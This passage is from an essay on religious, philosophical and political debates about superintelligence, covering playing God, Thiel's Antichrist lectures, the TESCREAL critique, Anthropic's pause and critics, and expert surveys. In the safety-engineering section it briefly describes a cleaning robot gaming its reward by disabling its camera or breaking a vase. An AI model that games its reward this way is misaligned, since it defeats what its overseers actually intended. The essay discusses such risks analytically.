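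On this view, an engineer who makes nothing may be neglecting a duty, which reverses the usual charge of playing God. Some theologians think the view goes too far. When Pope John Paul II wrote in 1981 that workers share in the Creator's activity, the American theologian Stanley Hauerwas objected that God had finished creating and that people are at most God's representatives. The two sides may differ less in practice than in theory, because Hefner accepts that co-creators can do wrong and Hauerwas still gives God's representatives work to do. Both need some other way to judge a particular machine, and one possibility is Ted Peters's question of whether the technology serves what is good.

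Rosen describes instructions from the Jewish golem tradition, by Rabbi Eleazar in medieval Germany, for bringing clay to life by reciting combinations of Hebrew letters over it. Eleazar forbade anyone to do this alone or for private benefit. He evidently did not think making an artificial man was wrong in itself, and his rule has something in common with Leo's preference for Nehemiah.

Muslim sources also allow humans to make things but reserve the power to give life for God. The Quran describes humans as God's deputies on earth. It also tells how Jesus shaped a bird from clay and breathed into it, and it came alive, but only with God's permission. According to a well-known saying of Muhammad, on the day of judgement God will order people who made images of living things to bring them to life, and they will fail. A strict reader could use these texts against anyone who claims to have created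 a living mind, but they have little bearing on a program that nobody claims is alive.

Modern Muslim scholars discuss law and public benefit more than the charge of usurping God. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), the legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub builds an approach to AI around *maslaha*, roughly the good or the public interest. Some Muslim jurists understand it as letting people weigh benefits against harms, which might give a government good reason to build powerful AI quickly. Others hold that certain duties apply whatever the balance of benefits and harms, so a profitable system could still be forbidden. Elmahjub finds support for both views in the Islamic tradition. He argues for a plurality of ethical standards because Western ideas have dominated the discussion. Secular philosophers disagree in much the same way about whether to judge acts by their results.

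### Could a machine rank with a person?

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. They argued that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than another form of it, since a program performs tasks, whereas a person understands through a body, relationships with others, and a desire for truth. They also said that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival deserves serious attention.

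These two claims are compatible, because a machine can be dangerous without understanding anything as people do. But the first has annoyed some readers who take superintelligence seriously. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised Leo's encyclical for the same approach. He wrote that humanity faces "a kind of grand humbling" as machines overtake it at the kinds of thinking it values most. He thinks Leo avoids the subject by saying that AI cannot "really" do certain things, when people need the Church to tell them where human meaning will come from.

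Evangelical Protestants addressed the question in 2019, when the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signers expected AI to surpass many human abilities but denied that this would affect anyone's worth, which they believe comes from being made in God's image rather than from ability. They also denied that any AI could take God's place as the creator of life, so in their view people who try to play God in that sense will fail. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore took a much stricter position when he signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

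Unbelievers can accept much of this answer. Hardly anyone thinks a baby has fewer rights than a chess champion, so most people already believe that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability. But unbelievers can't explain that belief by saying that people are made in God's image. The answer also doesn't help a translator who no longer feels useful after losing a job to a machine.

Jewish law has an older discussion of whether an artificial man could count as a person. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not be one of the ten men needed for public prayer. He reasoned from the Talmudic story in which Rabbi Zeira returns to dust a speechless man whom Rava had created. Ashkenazi argued that this would have been murder if the creature were a person, and that Zeira would not have destroyed something so useful if it could have counted toward the ten.

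Rava's creature was found out because it could not speak, a test that a language model would pass. The writer Yuval Levin, whom Polonetsky and Tene quote on the encyclical, cites a psalm about idols that "have mouths but cannot speak", which warns that people who trust in idols become like them. *Antiqua et Nova* cites the same psalm and adds that AI may be more seductive than a statue because it can talk, or seem to. In this argument, people can harm themselves by treating a machine's output as wisdom and by coming to think of their own judgement as mere computation, whether or not the machine has a mind.

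Leo denies that machines are sentient. Olah, speaking at the same event, was less sure. He said his research team keeps finding internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. A state that plays the role of fear in a program need not involve any feeling. If it did, the builders would face a moral question that the encyclical's political proposals do not address, because a public body could mistreat such a machine as easily as a company could.

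### Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, sees more danger in the people trying to stop technology than in those building it. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, a deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes recordings of him saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

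Thiel argues that people who are frightened enough of nuclear war, climate change or AI will accept whatever government promises to protect them. Because these dangers are worldwide, the government would have to be worldwide too, and whoever took it over would rule everybody, with no foreign country left to flee to. Thiel finds this foretold in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which destruction comes suddenly on people who are talking of "peace and safety". He calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he regards such people as naive helpers rather than villains.

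Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. PBS's *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (2026) reports that the Catholic universities first linked with the event all denied official involvement. Paolo Benanti, a priest who had advised Pope Francis on AI, likened the plan to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). Thiel answered in July with *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a First Things essay written with Sam Wolfe, in which he says the subject interests him mostly "because nobody else is talking about it".

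People who don't believe in the Antichrist can share part of this worry. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and so an existential risk. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would require inspectors to track advanced chips in every country, and a bad government could abuse that power. But states can ban something together without forming a world government, as they did when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

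Thiel's theory treats talk of catastrophe and promises of safety as signs of the Antichrist, so anyone who believes it can't tell a person warning of a real danger from one of the Antichrist's helpers. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He thinks Thiel may well be sincere, but that the theory closes the debate, because nobody who believes a law serves the Antichrist can negotiate its details in good faith.

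Thiel applies his fear of concentrated power unevenly. A company that controlled a superintelligence might rule the world as completely as any government, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology. Leo and Thiel both fear a few people ruling everyone, but Leo is thinking mainly of those who own the machines and Thiel of those who would regulate them. Both draw on the same chapter of Thessalonians. The line Leo quoted at the presentation, in which Paul tells his readers to stay awake, comes three verses after Thiel's.

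### Is mastering nature arrogant?

In 2023 the columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the people creating AI "want, possibly unconsciously, to be God". The philosopher Ben Bayer replied in *If Creating AI Is 'Playing God,' Make the Most of It*. His article appeared in New Ideal, the journal of the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes the ideas of the atheist novelist Ayn Rand. Bayer points out that Noonan offers no real evidence about anyone's unconscious wishes. He adds that critics made the same complaint about anaesthetics for women in labour, arguing that God had ordained the pain. He thinks people should play God more often if that means understanding nature in order to improve human life.

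Noonan had cited Adam and Eve, and Bayer accuses her of altering the story. She wrote that the serpent promised Eve she would be like God, "knowing all". Bayer points out that in Genesis the serpent promises knowledge of good and evil, which he thinks any conscientious person should want. But he leaves out that the serpent also promises Eve she will be like God.

Bayer's more important concession is that people can cause disasters by meddling with forces they don't understand. His example is Walter Freeman, who promoted a quick form of lobotomy in the United States despite poor results and the objections of more experienced colleagues. Freeman's operations killed or disabled many patients. Bayer says Freeman's fault was "criminally foolhardy ignorance" and had nothing to do with playing God.

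That distinction works well for anaesthetics, but it does not clearly acquit the builders of superintelligence. Olah told the Vatican audience that AI models remain mysterious in important ways even to the people who train them. Someone who admires reason as much as Bayer does could conclude that these builders should understand their machines much better before making them more powerful. Bayer treats demands for regulation as superstition, and so never considers the objection that the builders know too little.

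### What belief in God adds

Much of what Leo says about power does not depend on religious premises. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse finds that the encyclical's most searching points overlap with secular work on human rights and technology, including his own. He argues that this agreement should carry weight because the starting points are so different. It should carry some weight, but the starting points are not completely independent. Leo says he listened to scientists, engineers and political leaders before he wrote, and they had been following the same public debates as Risse.

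Religious writers contribute more on questions that secular critics say less about. People who assess an AI system's risks ask what it might do to people, but rarely ask what its makers want it for or what kind of people its users will become. Leo and Levin ask both questions. An atheist can ask them too, but may find it harder to explain why a contented user who lets a machine make every decision has lost anything. Believers can say that this person has stopped doing what God made people for. Because that argument will persuade only those who already accept it, it is less useful for making laws than for guiding a congregation.

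The sharpest disagreements are within religions. Leo and Walther are both Catholics, but Leo wants the builders to change how they work, while Walther wants them to stop. Thiel, another Christian, fears the people who would stop them. Rosen, Polonetsky and Tene all argue from Jewish sources, but Rosen sees AI as a cure for Babel, while it reminds the other two of the tower. This fits Waytz and Young's finding that religious belief has no consistent connection with aversion to playing God. Believers' views of superintelligence seem to depend more on whom they trust with power and how soon they expect such machines than on their scripture.

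## Are predictions of superintelligence themselves hubris, religion or salesmanship?

Some secular critics think people who predict superintelligence have a religion of their own. Others call them vain or suspect them of selling something. These charges can't settle whether the prediction is true, but they matter to anyone who has to take the technical arguments on trust.

### Vanity

Ball thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of "super-smart men (it's always men)" who make things the rest of us cannot understand. In his view, even their warnings are boasts, since they imply that AI is dangerous because such geniuses made it. He says the companies also treat technical progress as almost a law of nature, which discourages people from asking whether it should stop.

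James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that this vanity is useful to the builders. By warning of catastrophe, they cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires a lot of money, little regulation and decisions by a few people. His best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire them, and Altman was soon back. O'Sullivan concludes that it was all about profit. The episode shows how much power Microsoft had, but it is weaker evidence of what the employees believed, since someone could sincerely want to save humanity and think Altman was the best person to lead the effort.

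O'Sullivan says the story about superintelligence serves companies that want little regulation, but he also complains that governments have aimed their strictest rules at the largest AI models. For example, a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, made developers share safety information with the government. This weakens his argument, because a company that wanted little regulation would do better to call its product harmless.

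He also observes that since the middle of the last century, experts have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades. That is close enough to attract investors but too far away for anyone to hold the experts to it. Predictions deserve distrust when their date keeps moving back, but recent ones have put human-level AI closer. Geoffrey Hinton, for one, has kept shortening his estimate, so we will find out fairly soon whether he is wrong.

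In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". She describes asking Yoshua Bengio at a conference how a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could be superhuman merely because it solves problems faster. She thinks the word teaches people to undervalue themselves. But she agrees with Bengio that powerful, unpredictable AI systems are dangerous and that governments need to control them better. A machine that feels nothing might still plan a war better than any general, but Vallor is right that forecasters could say so without calling it superhuman.

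Vanity is a good reason to discount forecasts that flatter the forecaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which a man who runs an AI company would naturally like to believe. Vanity explains the warnings less well, because builders who say they don't know how to control their product are admitting a failure. The charge of hubris fits best when builders claim to be the right people to make superintelligence. People can predict superintelligence without making that claim. Nate Soares, for example, expects it but denies that anyone is fit to build it.

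### Religion

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the best-known academic comparison in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", which likens the books of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the author feels out of place in a flawed world, expects a perfect one to replace it, and hopes to live there in a better body. The ancient writers looked forward to resurrection, while Moravec and Kurzweil hope to copy their minds into computers. In Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says that humans are "inherently religious" and suggests that AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have given up more ordinary beliefs.

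Some AI builders do use religious language. Two years before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post that the most successful founders are "on a mission to create something closer to a religion", though he meant company founders in general. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, set up a church to worship a godhead based on AI. Amodei hopes that AI will be the latest in "a long line of technological miracles".

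But people who use religious words for a technology, such as calling penicillin a miracle, do not usually worship it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei complained about AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said of others in the industry that "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something". Some of the most religious phrases also come from critics. Newport writes that the labs are "summoning an AI messiah", and Torres writes that they want a "Machine God", but neither quotes a builder using those words.

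Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer who writes Idle Words, set out the case for superintelligence fairly in 2016 before attacking it. As he described it, minds exist and are made of ordinary matter, and nothing in physics limits them to human intelligence. Someone who assumes otherwise might be making the same mistake as a person who has seen only animals and thinks nothing could outrun a cheetah. Computers can still get much faster, and a machine mind would work at their speed. Whatever its goals, improving itself would help it achieve them.

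Cegłowski then says people who accept all this can have the comforts of faith without first believing in God, because they imagine building one. He also defends judging an argument from the outside. If visitors in robes tell you a UFO is coming, you can sensibly send them away even if you can't refute them, because everything else about them suggests a cult.

This is good advice for someone with no other way to check. It was also more persuasive in 2016, when most people worrying about superintelligence belonged to a few small circles. The worry has since spread to people with very different beliefs and backgrounds, so it is harder to explain by the habits of one group.

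In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) divides stories about the end of the world into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in predictions about AI and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

That doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. A story about an asteroid has the same six stages whether or not one is coming, so we have to look at the sky to find out. The stages also fit Kurzweil's predictions better than those of Soares and Yudkowsky, who say that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die and there will be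 no utopia.

Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which people have expected the world to end. The list is a good reason to be wary of prophets, but people can only read it if the world has not ended. They will therefore always find that every past date on it was wrong, whatever the odds were at the time.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make the broadest version of the charge. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. The definitions below follow Ozy Brennan's critical reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

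| Letters | Movement | What its members believe |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death |
| E | Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" mind |
| S | Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| C | Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better (Yudkowsky founded this community) |
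| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

In a paper that Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building a general AI to the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement. They say people pursuing this goal use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres fears that the promised heaven is only for a few, who would copy their minds into computers and leave everyone else behind. Torres points out that Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain preserved and digitised.

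Brennan agrees that the label helps outsiders see assumptions they might miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives, but both believe AI is among the most important technologies for the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But plenty of effective altruists fear AI without being transhumanists. Brennan is also "all for religion" if a community working for a better world counts as one.

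That last answer is too easy, because Torres's complaint is partly that the better world would leave most people out. But the eugenic ancestry of TESCREAL ideas is weak evidence about the forecasts. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, devised the correlation coefficient that psychologists use to study aversion to playing God, and it works well. The TESCREAL thesis is more useful for asking what the builders want. If they hope that posthumans will replace us, the rest of us might lose even if the technology did what they intended.

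### Does doom sell?

The blogger Rod Trent argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't need to invent a marketing department because it already has one, "called 'existential risk'". He thinks Amodei's proposal to slow the most advanced AI protects the leading companies from competition. His argument is economically plausible. A company that says its next model might be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the model will be powerful. If new safety rules cost every developer $50 million a year, a very large company would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to close.

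The obvious reply to the charge of salesmanship is that companies rarely advertise that a product may kill its buyers. Cigarette companies, for example, spent decades denying that smoking caused cancer. Torres imagines the head of McDonald's announcing a 25 percent chance that everyone who eats its burgers in the next year will die. Torres uses the example to argue that the authorities should stop such people, but it also shows how odd the announcement would be as a sales pitch.

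Nobody buys cigarettes because they cause cancer, but an AI system's ability to plan and act without help makes it both useful and dangerous. A warning about that ability can therefore attract customers as well as frighten them.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening on 30 November 2026, after Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. He wanted the time to improve its security and alignment. The rise was worth about $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the company's share offering. Amodei's caution clearly did not put investors off that morning, but the shares had been trading for only eleven days, and some buyers may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption.

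Another reply is that Turing, Wiener and Good gave versions of the warning before there was an AI industry to promote. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. So marketing can't explain where the idea came from, though it might explain why companies repeat it.

The warning also helped to create the industry. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) described Yudkowsky as a key source of the ideas behind it who later changed his mind. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If so, some of the builders entered the field because they took the danger seriously, which fits poorly with the idea that they invented the danger to sell chatbots.

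Some people have also paid a price for speaking out. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers more freely, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic shortly before his shares would have vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

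These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. When the American preacher Harold Camping predicted that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011, some of his listeners gave up their jobs or savings. Someone who already suspects that belief in superintelligence is a religion will even see such sacrifices as confirmation.

A company can profit from an executive's warnings even when he is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf observes that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race he wants to slow. He adds that it was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion (roughly a quarter of the world's annual output). We can believe everything Amodei writes and still want someone else to decide how fast AI should advance.

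### The company that warns and builds

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They call on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

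The signers disagree about almost everything else. Soares thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, while Gary Marcus calls such scenarios absurd. Torres signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They could all sign because the accusation is about whether Anthropic acts on its stated beliefs, which doesn't depend on how dangerous AI really is. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said they were all alarmed by any company that convinces itself everyone will benefit if it wins.

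Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's main complaints about Anthropic: that it warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic has a serious case for building anyway. In a passage of Claude's constitution quoted by Lansing in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave. Amodei adds that not building AI also has victims. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he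 rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain it.

Amodei is right that the odds are not fixed, but a careful company can also worsen them by making its rivals hurry. Suppose that without Anthropic, a careless company would build the first superintelligence, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If Anthropic joins the race, each company is equally likely to finish first, and Anthropic's machine would carry a 10 percent risk. The overall risk then falls to 17.5 percent if competition raises the careless company's risk to 25 percent, but Anthropic makes things worse if competition raises that risk above 30 percent. Nobody has measured these numbers, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to choose estimates that favour it.

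In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), admits that he is not confident what the right thing to do is in a race to build superintelligence. But he argues that anyone who sets out to build it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and then said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and if he still believes that, he should have given Cooper a plainer answer.

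The November delay is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Nolan adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. These are real sacrifices, but the company chose the delay itself and can end it when it likes, whereas the commitments it dropped in February were supposed to bind it even when pausing was inconvenient.

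Anthropic's record on regulation is also mixed. Lansing says the company opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one. That is slightly unfair, because after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had also been circulating a draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Its head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything the company would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it.

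In November Amodei asked for tougher rules, including independent testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. An equal wait for everyone would tend to keep developers in their current order, which benefits a company that is ahead. It could still be a good rule, just as passengers want safety inspections even though large airlines can afford them more easily than small ones.

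The statement may also discourage executives from speaking about a risk, if critics punish only the companies that admit it. Its signers could use Anthropic's own warnings against the company, but a company that had never mentioned the danger would be harder to accuse of hypocrisy.

### Can the labs build it at all?

If the labs could not possibly succeed, their talk of superintelligence would be vain even if they meant it sincerely. Newport wrote on 10 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". He thinks they still need many key innovations and that making language models bigger will not be enough. He also thinks the labs are avoiding the technical details when they say their models will work out the rest by improving themselves.

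Over the next two months AI solved several famous mathematical problems. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this claim about the pattern of the prime numbers since 1859. The same month OpenAI settled how many operations a Fourier transform needs in a standard model of computation, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* Engineers use the Fourier transform to split a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies.

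These results make Newport's confidence about how far AI still has to go harder to justify. The Fourier result is the most relevant to his doubts about self-improvement, because better algorithms are one way AI improves. But a proof about the number of operations does not guarantee a faster program, since the new method may be slower for signals of any practical size.

None of this shows that the labs can build a superintelligence, which would have to excel at far more than mathematics. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof. A system can therefore make a million attempts and learn from the failures without harming anyone, but it can't practise running a country that way. The proofs also don't show what a more powerful machine would try to do.

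The premises that Idle Words sets out about minds and matter weaken Newport's doubt that superintelligent machines are possible at all. His doubts about current methods are more reasonable. Even if he is right that bigger language models are not enough, he could be wrong about how long the labs will take to find what is missing. Having AI systems choose and carry out a long research project on AI, where no computer can quickly check the results, would be a better test than having them prove another theorem.

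## Have ridicule, fear and moral objection changed what experts say and governments do?

Most people can't judge whether the labs will find what is missing, so they rely on experts to say what they think. For a long time, experts who took superhuman machines seriously had reason to keep quiet. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do most of what a human mind can) in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe". People at conferences still rolled their eyes at the idea when DeepMind started in 2010.

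Some of this embarrassment came from the field's history. Herbert Simon and others had promised too much, and governments had cut funding after criticism like Lighthill's. Researchers who remembered this learned to promise less, and they could see a colleague who talked about superintelligence as a threat to the field's funding.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

Researchers could avoid the stigma by discussing the same worries in different words. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is about accidents rather than extinction. Its main example is a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera, and if it is rewarded only for cleaning quickly, it might knock over a vase. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it pursues the goal it was given instead of the one people meant. But the paper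 says that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative.

They had a good scientific reason for this approach, since experimenters can build a misbehaving robot but not a superintelligence. Respectability was probably part of the appeal too, because a student could now publish work on such problems without telling a supervisor that humanity might die out. Nobody has measured how much this mattered.

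The disadvantage is that some problems may not appear in weak systems. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six authors, later contrasted an engineering approach, based on the faults of existing systems, with a philosophical one, based on how extremely advanced systems would behave. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sees a related divide among AI researchers.

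In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, many experts also complained that popular stories about superintelligence distract the public from what the technology can currently do. One scholar said that books like Bostrom's make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie there.

### Whose views does the public hear?

Stigma can mislead the public even if nobody lies. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers are worried about superintelligence and 70 are not. If ridicule leaves only a tenth of the worried researchers willing to speak, while half of the others do, the public hears 3 worried experts and 35 unworried ones, and concludes that about 8 percent of experts are worried. If the unworried researchers are later stigmatized instead, and the two rates are swapped without anyone changing their mind, the public hears 15 worried experts and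 7 unworried ones, and concludes that about 68 percent are worried.

Something like the second situation may now exist in some circles. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI's glitches writes that a sceptic is "the worst thing you can be in the AI world". In the policy conversations the artist has joined, people who raise doubts apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist they are not.

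People have less reason to hide their views in a confidential survey. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction had made worry about it respectable. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, the same as in their 2016 survey, when the worry still invited ridicule. The typical private estimate therefore seems to have changed much less than the public conversation. But 5 percent is also a convenient answer for someone who has no idea, so the match may be weaker evidence than it appears.

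### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore hold both views, which are compatible because people can exaggerate a real danger.

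Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21 percent knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip example. Those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely than the rest to think people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly (15 percent compared with 41 percent).

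Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find a worry silly don't read about it. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but that wouldn't show that astronomers doubt astrology because they are unfamiliar with it.

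Field also ran a small experiment that counts against the explanation that ignorance of the arguments is the main obstacle. He randomly gave participants one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay from 2000 and, for comparison, an ordinary news story about AI misuse. None of them clearly changed opinions. A few minutes' reading may be too little, but if the explanation were right, reading Russell should have made some difference. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Both surveys are too old to show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

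### Could someone manufacture the doubt?

Honest doubt can also be useful to people who don't care whether it is correct. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies might cast doubt on the risks of superintelligence, as cigarette makers had done with the link between smoking and cancer. From the 1950s the tobacco industry could make regulation seem premature without proving that smoking was safe, by persuading officials and the public that scientists had not settled the matter.

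Baum thought the method might work even better for AI. The people who know most about the technology also build it, as if agronomists employed by tobacco growers had been the main experts on lung cancer. Many computer scientists were already sincerely sceptical, so a company could quote them without paying them. Nobody can settle the question by experiment if the experiment might cause the catastrophe. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and found only hints that anyone had politicised their doubts.

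Executives at the leading AI companies have themselves warned of extinction, so the companies have mostly not followed the tobacco industry's example. Baum had allowed for this too, suggesting that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, which is close to the charge of salesmanship. A company could gain from either doubt or alarm, so an official can't tell from its interests which is justified. Baum advised asking whether a speaker's analysis came before or after the conclusion.

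### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

Critics often accuse people who talk about extinction of distracting everyone from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took this view, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first was run in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about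 benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

| What people rated after reading extinction headlines | Change compared with reading none |
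|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 in the first experiment, +0.25 in the third |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 in the first, +0.12 in the third (not significant after correction) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 in the second (borderline), +0.11 in the third (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 in the second, +0.07 in the third (neither significant after correction) |

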